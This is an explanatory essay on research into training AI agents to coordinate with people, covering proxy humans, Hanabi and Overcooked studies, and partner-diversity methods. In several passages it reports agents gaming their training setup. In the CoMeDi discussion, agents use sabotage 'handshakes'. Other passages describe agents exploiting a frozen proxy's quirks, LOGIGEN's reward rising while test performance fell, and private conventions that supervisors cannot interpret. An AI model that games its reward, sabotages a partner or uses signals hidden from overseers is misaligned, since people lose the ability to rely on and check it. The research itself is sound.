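Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried the same thing with much harder material, chess, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. They searched its neural network for ideas that human players lack, then taught some of them to four leading grandmasters.

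They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers $v$. When AlphaZero plans, it compares many possible continuations. If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the line it prefers and $z_t^-$ the activity at the same point in a worse line, the method solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_t^- \text{ for every } t.$$

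To find a concept, Schut and colleagues looked for the simplest direction in AlphaZero's internal activations that was at least as strongly present throughout the preferred line of play as in the alternative. They kept only concepts that helped another program learn from examples and that contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept.

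In one of these positions, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

In a 2023 preprint, Schut and colleagues reported that all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose after trying to solve such positions and studying its moves. With so few people and only a before-and-after comparison, practice could account for some of the gain. The players were also among the best in the world, and a filter had already removed the concepts that were hard to teach. Even so, the result is good evidence that people can learn some of what a program learns by self-play.

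### A good move and an arbitrary code

Both studies concern strategies that are good in themselves. Anyone gains by accepting three small losses to reach the large rewards, and the queen's retreat is a strong move whoever plays it. The rules of a game can lead people and machines to the same ideas. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), many human chess concepts can be recovered from AlphaZero's network even though nobody taught it any. In the drinks game, by contrast, nothing would lead a second learner to decide that the circle means coffee.

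Neither machine had learned to cooperate with a partner, either. The program in the networks experiment played alone, and AlphaZero trained against an opponent. A private convention would have been useless to both, so the experiments cannot show how well people would learn one.

Suppose Ben chooses whom to copy by score, as Brinkmann and colleagues' participants did. Ana scores 1 in every round, so he picks her. Her code is well worth learning if he inherits her assistant along with her job, but on average it is no help with an assistant from another run. So a convention could pass through many successive users as long as the machine stayed the same. But users of two different assistants would have no reason to adopt each other's codes, since both users score equally well.

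Ben would also need better demonstrations than a log of buttons and drinks, because the log doesn't show what Ana wanted. Participants in the network experiment could see the reward for every move, so they could work out why the early losses were worth taking.

People may also be able to learn a strategy from a demonstration even if they could not have predicted it. Only one person in 600 found the winning strategy unaided, so hardly anyone would have foreseen the machine's moves. Afterwards, people behaved more like the machines. In the generation that copied the machines directly, the odds that a move matched the machines' usual choice were about three times as high as in the all-human populations, and in the last generation they were about twice as high. These figures measure imitation, though, and people in the two studies were not asked to predict the machine's next move.

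People can also perform a strategy without being able to explain it. Schut and colleagues say their concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them, and their best description of the queen's retreat is roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A supervisor could not tell from that description which move to expect. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants saw the machine's average score and watched four complete solutions before they had to demonstrate the strategy themselves. Someone who must approve an unfamiliar move before anyone knows how it turns out has much less evidence to judge it by.

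## How well can a model learned from human data stand in for a person?

A proxy human usually begins with behaviour cloning on recordings of people doing the task. The designer chooses the model $\hat{\pi}_H$ that makes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat{\pi}_H(a_i \mid s_i)$$

as small as possible. Here $a_i$ is the action a person took in situation $s_i$, and $N$ is the number of recorded actions. This prediction error is low when the model gives a high probability to what people really did. The designer then freezes the model and trains the agent to find a best response to it.

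### What freezing prevents

In the drinks game, two learners arrive at a code because each lucky success adds balls to both players' urns, but a frozen model's urns never gain any. If the recorded people pressed a picture of a teacup for tea, the model keeps doing so, and the assistant has to learn what that means. If they pressed circles and squares at random, the assistant's expected score is 1/3 however long it trains and whatever it does, while two learners would have reached 1. Freezing the model avoids private codes, but it also gives up the reward that a new code would bring.

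The agent still picks up any code that is already in the recordings, and different people may have used different codes. Suppose half of them used the square for coffee and the triangle for juice, the other half did the reverse, and everyone used the circle for tea. A model that ignores the past mixes the two habits, so an assistant working with it can get the drink right at most 2/3 of the time. A model with memory can keep to one habit for a whole session, as a real person would, so the assistant can learn from an early mistake which habit its partner has. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a cloned model with memory predicted their Minecraft players better than one without, and they suggest that it can represent a mixture of people with different skills.

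The designer's choice of whom to record therefore matters a good deal. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) paired Hanabi players of all levels with human experts they had not met. The 14 self-rated experts averaged 23.14 points with these partners, and the 17 beginners averaged 9.12. The same beginners averaged 14.82 with an agent that had trained against a clone of ordinary players from a general board game site. The groups are small, but the pattern suggests that human experts' conventions can shut out beginners much as a machine's conventions do. A proxy that copied those experts would pass their conventions on to the agent trained with it.

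### What a frozen partner lacks

Cloned models make small mistakes that compound. If a model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something no person would do, its chance of getting through 400 steps without doing so is $0.99^{400}$, or less than 2 per cent. After such a mistake, it may be in a situation that nobody recorded, where its next action is little more than a guess. The cloned cooks of Carroll and colleagues sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that made a cook move at random after three steps in the same place. Cloned models also tend to do worse at the task than the people they copy. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, attribute this partly to a shortage of expert recordings.

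The agent inherits this narrow experience. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) adapted unit tests from software engineering to see how Overcooked agents handle awkward kitchen situations. In one test, the agent should deliver a finished soup that is sitting on a counter, and in another it should take over the jobs of a partner who has stopped playing. None of the agents they trained, including several that practised with varied models of people, passed more than 65 per cent of the tests. A hand-written planning program passed 86 per cent of the tests about unusual situations.

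The agents' average reward showed little sign of these failures. Starting training from a wider range of situations made agents pass more tests but lowered their average reward. A designer who chose the agent that earned the most reward with the proxy might therefore choose the less dependable one.

A frozen model also doesn't learn, because its weights are fixed, but a model with memory can still change its actions in response to what its partner has just done. It can only react in ways that resemble the recordings it was trained on, though, and these usually show people playing with other people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* points out that such recordings probably miss what happens when a person loses trust in a partner, and may then change strategy or stop trying. The recordings also leave large parts of a game unexplored, because every recorded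 player starts with some basic sense of how to play.

### Eight models of a house builder

The most thorough test of proxies for an assistance game is AssistanceZero, a Minecraft project by Laidlaw and colleagues. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person sees the finished house, shown as a transparent blueprint. Both gain a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point whenever either makes a mistake. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the person does.

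In half of the researchers' 18 recorded sessions, one of five builders worked alone. In the other half, an experienced player who did not see the blueprint helped the builder. The two could watch each other but had no other way to communicate.

Laidlaw and colleagues used this material and the rules of the game to make eight models of a builder. Two learned to earn as much reward as possible without using any recordings, one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the other with AlphaZero. Three were clones, one fitted to the solo sessions, one to the assisted sessions and one to both. The last three added search to the clones, looking ahead for actions that would earn reward but favouring those to which the clone gave a high probability.

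| Model | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with a helper | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
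| Clone plus search, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| Clone plus search, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| Clone plus search, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | | | 42% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 15 per cent to the action the person chose, which is good when thousands of actions are possible. The AlphaZero model's error of 6.85 corresponds to about 0.1 per cent. The models that only pursued reward also built far faster than anyone in the study, so an assistant trained with them would be preparing for a partner who hardly needs help.

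The clones predicted people best but built too slowly, which Laidlaw and colleagues attribute to compounding errors. Adding search brought the speed close to that of real people but made the predictions slightly less accurate. The close match in speed is partly a result of tuning, because the researchers chose how strongly to keep the search near the clone's behaviour based on what gave a human pace. The model finished 60 per cent of the house in five minutes when this setting was weaker and 36 per cent when it was stronger.

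The assisted sessions record people reacting to a helper, so they are directly relevant to the complaint that proxies don't adapt. The clone fitted to these sessions predicted assisted builders slightly better than the clone fitted to solo sessions did, with an error of 2.06 against 2.15. For people building alone, the two clones' errors were almost equal. So the recordings seem to contain some human adaptation, though each clone learned from only nine sessions. That adaptation was to one skilled human helper, and people might respond quite differently to a program that makes stranger mistakes.

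For the models fitted to all sessions, search also raised the prediction error more when a helper was present, by 0.21 compared with 0.09 for people alone. The chosen proxy was thus least accurate for people with a helper, which was the situation it had to simulate.

### From the proxy to real people

Training a good assistant was difficult even with the proxy builder frozen. Early in training, an assistant using PPO lost points because most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the builder will do next, then uses these predictions in a search to plan the assistant's actions. The proxy builder therefore shapes the assistant both as a training partner and as the source of its expectations about people.

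Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the others, similar to cross-play. Assistants trained with the cloned models plus search did best overall. Those trained with the reward-only models, which act like ideal builders, did worst and were a poor match for realistic builders. But the test can't show much about people outside the recordings, because six of the eight models came from the same five builders.

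For the final comparison, the researchers used the clone plus search fitted to all sessions. With this proxy, the assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the builder's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant that learned by imitation, first from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from the recorded human helper, built about 3 per cent of the house and saved the builder four actions.

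Sixteen people then each built their own house five times, first for practice and then alone, with each assistant and with a human expert. The order of the last four rounds varied between participants, and they did not know which partner they had. On a scale from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

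Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which the assistant built the walls one block too high. The person removed one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helped remove the rest. Neither had to learn a code, because a builder would take away a wrong block anyway.

This is good evidence that an assistant can learn to help real people from a frozen model and 18 recordings. It is weaker evidence about how faithful the model has to be, since nobody tried the assistants from the other seven models with people. The study also had no co-trained assistant, so we can't tell whether freezing the builder made the result better, worse or just easier to obtain.

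### Hidden proxies for Hanabi

Researchers also use proxies to test agents. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built four artificial Hanabi players, two for the two-player game and two for the three-player game, and invited others to have their agents play with them. Their data consisted of 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from an online community that follows the H-Group conventions, a documented collection of strategies. One convention is to give a hint when a teammate is about to discard a 5, since each colour has only one 5.

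The researchers first trained clones to imitate the human players. The clones were brittle, especially in three-player games, where they lost all their lives and scored nothing about 71 per cent of the time. To make the final proxies, the researchers had each clone practise with copies of itself, under a penalty for departing from the original clone's choices. The proxies are therefore products of self-play, kept close to human data by the penalty. The three-player proxies scored nothing in about 0.3 per cent of games, and their average score was about 21, roughly 14 to 16 points higher than the clones' average. The two-player proxies averaged just under 23.

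That makes it important to check that the proxies still play like people. In recorded two-player games that the clones had not seen, the proxies' preferred move matched the human's 63 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the clones. With three players, the figures were about 44 and 51 per cent. The proxies also scored well when playing with the clones. Dizdarević and colleagues went through one game move by move and found that the proxies followed the conventions in 88 per cent of their turns. Most of the failures looked like a player confusing one convention with another.

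The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and knew roughly as much about the cards they played, but this is weaker evidence. A pair that swapped the meanings of "red" and "yellow" would give just as many hints, so a private code would not show up in these totals. Predicting individual moves and playing with the clones are better tests. The most direct test would compare people's games with the proxies to their games with other people, which Dizdarević and colleagues leave to future work.

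Entrants never get the proxies themselves. They register in advance, receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games in each version of the game, and play with the proxies over the internet. They may train on 3,079 released games, about 2 per cent of the collection. The secrecy is meant to stop entrants from tuning an agent to these four networks, which would raise its score without making it better at playing with humans.

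In the early results, the amount of human data mattered a lot. A best response to a clone of the full two-player collection averaged 22.59 with the proxies, almost as much as the proxies scored with themselves. A best response to a clone of only the released games averaged 19.41, less than the 21.04 averaged by a method that used no human games. With the methods tried so far, training on a small set of recordings may therefore prepare an agent for human play less well than training on none.

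### Taking away the pull towards human play

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the penalty's effect. They trained a new two-player clone, then trained eight copies of it through self-play for 20 billion steps each, with penalties ranging from none to very strong. The table shows five of the eight. The original clone predicted 67.4 per cent of human moves.

| Weight of the penalty | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games with no points |
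|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

Without the penalty, the agent kept less than half of the clone's ability to predict people. It scored higher with copies of itself than the clone did with its own copies, but its score dropped sharply when it played with the clone. Starting from human conventions did not keep the agent using them. Leaving them brought no advantage either, because agents with a moderate penalty got far more perfect games.

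A related test suggests how this can happen. When the researchers removed the penalty but kept the official proxies' other settings, the agents' scores collapsed soon after self-play began and then recovered slowly. It looks as though the first rounds of self-play erased much of what the clone knew, and the agents then found another way to play with each other. In the three-player game, the plain clone played clumsily but still used the proxies' conventions, averaging 7.19 with its own copies and 18.92 with two of the proxies. The agent trained without the penalty mostly did not use those conventions, and averaged 3.99 and 6.93 respectively.

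This result is a concern for live co-training because it shows that an assistant that starts out with human habits can lose them once reward alone drives its learning. But in this experiment both partners were free to drift together. A real person would bring the same habits to every round, which would help keep the assistant from drifting, as the penalty does.

### Can an agent exploit the flaws of its proxy?

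A frozen model cannot agree to a new code, but an agent can still learn how the model responds to unusual situations. For example, Carroll and colleagues made their cloned cooks move at random after three steps in one place. An agent could in principle learn to block a cook until this rule moved it out of the way, whereas a person would just find the blocking annoying. More generally, as Hu, Wu and colleagues describe, the recordings don't determine how a clone should respond to a convention that people never used, so the agent may build its strategy on responses that are accidents of the fitting.

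In their own Hanabi experiment, they trained a clone of human players on about 240,000 games, and it averaged 19.72 when paired with itself. An agent trained as a plain best response to the clone averaged 23.19 with it, which is suspiciously high for such a mediocre partner. The same agent averaged only 21.21 over 111 games with human experts, although one would expect a higher score because experts are stronger players than the clone.

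Hu, Wu and colleagues also built an agent that stayed closer to human play. It averaged 22.23 with the experts over 113 games and had a perfect score in 32 per cent of them, compared with 23 per cent for the plain best response. The differences in average score and in the rate of perfect scores both fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The second agent also trained with a better model of people and used search during play, and the researchers did not test these changes separately. The experiment suggests that the plain agent had overfitted to its clone, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from exploiting the clone's flaws.

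The damage was also modest. In a separate test with 56 players of all skill levels, the plain best response averaged 16.73 and the more human-like agent 17.18, a difference well within the margin of error. Both did better than the human experts, who averaged 14.54 with the same players.

A best response can score well without playing like a person. In the Hanabi challenge, the clone trained on the released games predicted 46 per cent of human moves in the two-player game. The agent that trained with this clone predicted only 25 per cent, although it scored far better with the hidden proxies. Training with a human-like partner teaches an agent to earn points with that partner, which may not require acting like a person. Self-play and network design could also explain some of the difference, since the agent began in self-play and, unlike the clone, had a network without memory.

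bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, looked at both sides of the partnership. In their game, two players herd virtual cattle into a circle, and the main decision is which animal to chase next. They derived a simple rule for this choice from human play and used it as a frozen partner for one agent, while another agent trained by self-play. Sixty-two students then played with one of the two agents or with the rule itself.

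The agent trained with the rule moved more like people than the self-play agent did, but less like people than the rule did. The students' movements did not differ significantly between the three groups. With five animals on the field, students made choices slightly less typical of human pairs when they played with the agent trained with the rule than with the rule. The choices of students who played with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from those of either group. A more human-like partner therefore didn't reliably lead to more typical human behaviour, at least in a game this simple, where all the agents used the same model of human movement.

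The same problem occurs with language models that play the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that an agent's training reward kept rising while its performance on a separate test fell, because it had learned the habits of an overly predictable simulated user. However, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that useful habits learned with imperfect simulated users carried over to people. Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the simulation's simple model of impatience was not designed to capture.

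As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically recording people working with the latest version of the agent and refitting the human model, so that it covers the situations the agent creates. This would also capture how people react to a machine. But those people would have begun to adapt to the agent, the refitted model would copy their adaptation, and the agent would then train against it. With enough repetitions, this becomes a slow form of live co-training, and a private convention could develop over successive rounds. The designers would at least have the recordings, and could show them to strangers before starting another round.

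## Can training partners be made without human data, and can they adapt?

Recordings of people are expensive to collect, and an agent can overfit to a model built from too few of them. Some researchers therefore make their training partners entirely in simulation. They aim for partners so varied that any new person will resemble some of them, then freeze the partners and train one agent to work with the whole group. Each partner may have private conventions, but an agent that has to work with many incompatible conventions cannot depend on any one of them.

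### Fictitious Co-Play

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced an influential method of this kind, Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers first trained 32 agents by self-play in Overcooked, each for a billion time steps. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so they could settle on different conventions, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise around a kitchen. The researchers kept three copies of each agent: one from before training, one that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. They froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent alongside them, choosing a partner at random for each game. The name comes from fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which agents practise against past versions of their opponents.

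Training with less skilled partners made a large difference. Averaged over five kitchens, an agent trained with the full method delivered 10.6 soups per game with a proxy human, while an agent trained with only the 32 finished partners delivered 4.7. With an untrained program as the partner, the first agent delivered 8.6 and the second 1.0. Varying the design of the training partners' neural networks raised the second agent's score with the proxy human from 4.7 to 7.0, but brought no improvement when the less skilled partners were already in the pool.

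This suggests that much of the benefit came from practice with unfamiliar situations, and less from practice with rival conventions. In the study that followed, people mostly stood still, which a fully trained partner rarely does. An agent that had only practised with experts would not have learned how to respond to a cook who stood in the way. Gessler and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about Overcooked in general.

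In that study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, and after every second game they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, one from a population of 32 that had learned together, or one trained with a model that imitated human players (p < 0.001 in each case). People also preferred it to all three, although the preference over the last was only just significant (p = 0.047). It used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

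### Partners built to disagree

Different random seeds don't guarantee different conventions. Separate runs of the Hanabi program Rainbow, for example, ended in nearly the same strategy. One remedy is to reward partners for acting differently, but Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that trivial differences can earn this reward. In a cooking game, two teams may divide the work identically but walk different routes to the pot. Their actions differ at many steps, yet a cook from one team could join the other without trouble.

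Their method, CoMeDi, instead looks for conventions that fail together. It builds a collection one convention at a time. If $D_{n-1}$ is the collection so far, the next convention $\pi_n$ should make

$$J(\pi_n, \pi_n) - \alpha \max_{\pi' \in D_{n-1}} J(\pi_n, \pi')$$

as large as possible. The first term is the reward when both partners follow the new convention. The second is the reward when one of them follows the most compatible convention already in the collection, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily this counts against the newcomer.

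Training on this formula alone produces sabotage. A cook can put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game and watch what its partner does. If the partner picks up the plate, the partner must come from the same convention, and the two cook normally. If the partner leaves it there, the cook ruins the game, because its reward now rises when the team does badly. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. The two conventions score as incompatible in training, although their cooks may work in the same way once the handshake is over.

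The handshake is an unusual kind of opaque strategy because the training rule rewards agents for telling partners from strangers, which a secret sign lets them do with almost no effort. A rule meant to prepare an agent for strangers can therefore lead to the kind of private code it was supposed to prevent.

Sarkar and colleagues remove the incentive to sabotage with a method they call mixed play. The game begins with a random mixture of moves from matched and mismatched pairs. It then switches without notice, at a random moment, to a normal game between matched partners, in which sabotage lowers their reward. A cook that sees an untouched plate can therefore no longer infer that it should sabotage the game. An agent trained with the resulting collection of partners outscored agents trained through self-play and through action-based variety when it played Overcooked with real people.

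### Does human data help more?

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, reopened the comparison with human data. They argue that a list of separate partners will always leave gaps between them, so they trained a generative model that can produce new ones. An encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, written $z$, which should capture the player's style. A decoder then predicts the player's next move from $z$ and the game so far. To make a new partner, the researchers draw a random $z$ and let the decoder play. The agent's policy $\pi$ should maximise

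$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z)}\left[J(\pi, \mu_z)\right],$$

where $\mu_z$ is the partner that $z$ produces and $p(z)$ is the distribution from which the researchers draw it.

The recorded games can come from programs, people or both. When they come from both, the model first learns from the simulated games. The researchers then adjust it with a small number of human recordings, find the average $z$ of those recordings, and draw new partners from near that average.

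Eighty people played in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new one called Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. The table shows the average scores. The maximum-entropy population in the third row is a group of self-play agents with a bonus for varied actions. "Direct" means that the agent trained with the partners themselves, and "generated" means that it trained with new partners from a model of those partners.

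| Source of the partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recordings of people | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum-entropy population and recordings | | 91 | | 93 |

An agent trained with a plain clone of people scored twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in one kitchen and two and a half times as much in the other, reversing the result of Strouse and colleagues. However, the clone was the best direct source of partners only in the harder kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the easier one, the maximum-entropy population and CoMeDi both did better without any human data. The combined agent scored highest in both kitchens, but in the harder one its lead over the clone-trained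 agent was not statistically significant (p = 0.43).

The methods also had different resources in the two studies, and each lost in the study where it had fewer. Liang and colleagues rebuilt Fictitious Co-Play with 8 self-play runs, a quarter of the original number. The smaller number probably explains only part of its poor result, because going from 32 runs to 8 in the original paper's test lowered deliveries by about 14 per cent. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and fitted the training clone to half of this data. Liang and colleagues had 15 recordings of the same length for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for the new kitchen.

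The type of kitchen matters too. CoMeDi's partners never used tomatoes, because a cook making onion soup and one making tomato soup can irreversibly spoil the pot, and the method's safeguard against sabotage rules out such combinations. The generative model trained on these partners never learned about tomatoes either. People use tomatoes without encouragement, so a few dozen recordings of them supplied a strategy that this simulated population lacked. Strouse and colleagues had warned that any method without human data may prepare an agent badly if people approach a task in a way that the reward does not reflect.

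### New kitchens and slower reactions

Work from 2026 looks for variety in other places, including the environment. Zhang and colleagues build on a 2025 result by Jha and colleagues, who found that self-play across many generated kitchens made an agent better with human partners, even though it trained only with copies of itself. Jha and colleagues had little success combining varied kitchens with varied partners. Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by also training the agent to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later, which it cannot do well without anticipating its partner's move. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

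The trained agent also adjusts to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot holds two onions and a nearer pot holds one. With a skilled partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to fetch the last onion. With a weak partner, it more often walks to the fuller pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

The 73 people who tested this agent said it got in their way less than any of the five alternatives, even though they played in kitchens that were new to it and that most of its rivals had trained in. Its training partners scored only 0.30 on the usual measure of variety, which compares how differently a group acts in the same situation. Partners scored 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for CoMeDi, so the measure is a poor guide to how well an agent will work with people. The study does not settle the dispute over human data,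 because none of the agents people played with had trained with a cloned human.

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) object that a half-trained program is clumsy in ways that people are not. Their partners are fully trained but have physical limits taken from studies of human perception and movement. The task is to land a spacecraft, with the agent firing the main engine and the partner firing the side thrusters. Each partner takes on average 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a control, then has to pause before its next action. It also fails to notice small changes in speed and angle. The researchers varied these limits to make 45 partners.

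The partners learned to fly the whole craft alone before the researchers froze them. Unlike the partners in Fictitious Co-Play, they therefore could not form a convention with another agent during training. Simmons and colleagues avoided simultaneous learning wherever they could, citing the danger of a "secret handshake" that a new human partner would not know.

Twenty people played the game alone in a pilot study. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for unrestricted programs. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the limited partners were 4.1 units from the people and the unrestricted programs were 7.4 units away, while two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 units apart. But people took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, more than twice as long as the limited partners.

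The benefit for teamwork is still unproven. The agent trained with the limited partners scored about the same as one trained with Fictitious Co-Play when both played with partners made by methods that neither had trained with. Simmons and colleagues have scheduled a study in which 100 people will play alone and with four types of agent. The study will also test whether cross-play between programs ranks the agents in the same order as scores with people do, which matters for much of the evidence on co-training.

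Their jointly trained agent scored about 28 points lower than the agent trained with the limited partners when each played with partners new to both. Typical scores were between 200 and 280, so this is a real disadvantage, but not a collapse like the one seen in Hanabi. A thruster moves the craft however the partner interprets it, so a pair has little use for private signals in this task.

### The price of variety

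All this variety has a cost. The more partners an agent must suit, the less closely it can coordinate with any one of them.

Suppose two players call heads or tails at the same moment and score a point if they match. An agent trained only with partners who always call heads will call heads too. Over ten rounds, it scores 10 with such a partner and 0 with one who always calls tails. An agent prepared for both kinds of partner has to guess in the first round, but it then hears its partner's call and can match it in the other nine. It averages 9.5 with either partner, giving up half a point with the one who calls heads to avoid scoring 0 with the one who calls tails.

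The loss depends on how quickly the agent can identify its partner. In this game, one round is enough. In the drinks game, a wrong drink rules out only one meaning of the button, so learning a new person's code takes longer. In Hanabi, three misread hints can end the game before the agent has learned anything. Kang and colleagues also found this loss with self-play across several kitchens, which lowered scores with familiar partners while raising them with strangers.

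So far, the partner in the coin game has always made the same call. If the partner adapts too, the players can fail to coordinate because both are adjusting. For example, if each player copies the other's last call and they start with heads and tails, they swap calls every round and never score. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Overcooked. Agents that had learned to adjust to fixed partners kept changing recipes when they met partners that were adjusting to them.

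As Biswas and colleagues recount, Loftin and Oliehoek proved in 2022 that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every adaptive partner in a repeated coordination game. The coin game illustrates why. Imagine a partner who calls heads forever if the agent's first call is heads, and otherwise calls at random forever. A second partner does the same with tails. An agent that knew which partner it had could easily work with either. An agent that doesn't know has at most an even chance of opening correctly with at least one of them. After a wrong opening, it can average no more than half a point per round, whatever it does later.

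Few people behave like these two partners. To avoid the problem, Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt in some orderly way. For example, one player might reason about how the other will adapt, while the other reasons only about fixed behaviour. The copying players would then stop swapping, because one would lead and the other would follow.

### Levels of frozen partners

NestRL, the method of Biswas and colleagues, uses this ordering as its training schedule. In its kitchen task, which has three possible salads, a divider separates two cooks, who have 40 time steps to deliver a dish. They cannot talk, so they must agree on a recipe by watching each other.

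A level-0 partner is a hand-written program that always makes the same salad and ignores the other cook. A level-1 partner trains with all three level-0 programs without being told which one it is working with. The level-2 agent, which is meant to work with people, trains with ten frozen level-1 partners.

A frozen partner can still adapt within a game. Its policy includes a memory that spans five successive games with the same partner, so it can respond to the agent without any change to its network. This is the main difference from Fictitious Co-Play, which also freezes its partners but does not train them to adjust to unfamiliar cooks. Formally, a level-$l$ agent treats its situation as a pair $(s, m)$, where $s$ is the state of the kitchen and $m$ is a model of a level-$(l-1)$ partner. The agent cannot observe $m$, so it has to infer it from the partner's behaviour.

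The cooks developed roles that nobody had programmed. Level-1 partners learned to wait, and settled on a recipe after the level-0 program in 85.5 per cent of games. The level-2 agent had practised with partners who wait, so it learned to settle on a recipe first, and did so in 79.6 per cent of games. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 per cent of the time.

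Biswas and colleagues then paired the agent with ten new level-1 partners, and it succeeded in 82 per cent of games. The same design trained only with level-0 programs succeeded in 63 per cent. The five other network designs they tried also improved when trained with adaptive partners, and one reached 92 per cent. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the partners than from the agent's design.

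A second kitchen has six recipes, and each partner can make only two of them. The agent learned to test its partner by picking up one ingredient and watching what the partner did. Partners who could use that ingredient reached for their own after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for those who could not. When the ingredient did not suit the partner, the agent switched in 61 per cent of cases, but only about a fifth of those games succeeded. Its overall success rate was 77 per cent because its first choice usually suited the partner. It may have remembered earlier games with that partner or read its movements. The other designs, trained only with fixed partners, succeeded in at most 41 per cent of games.

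For comparison, Biswas and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which had no practice with any of these partners. It read a description of the kitchen and chose from commands such as "chop" and "deliver". In the three-recipe kitchen it succeeded in 89 per cent of games, slightly more than NestRL. In the six-recipe kitchen it succeeded in only 33 per cent, although its success rate rose from 16 per cent in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth. General knowledge is enough when the partner can follow any lead, but not when the agent has to find out quickly what its partner can do.

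### What the theorem assumes

Biswas and colleagues also prove that their schedule prevents signalling conventions, which are joint solutions that rely on an arbitrary protocol and are incompatible with every other joint solution. A joint solution is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other.

The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. The hand-written level-0 programs contain no signalling conventions.
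2. Each learner finds the best possible policy for a pool of at least two partners, and some policy exists that does as well with each of them as a policy made for that partner alone.
3. The partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns with partner $j$, and $V_j^*$ the most that any policy could earn with that partner. With $k$ partners, the learner's average reward obeys

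$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j(\pi) \leq \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V_j^*.$$

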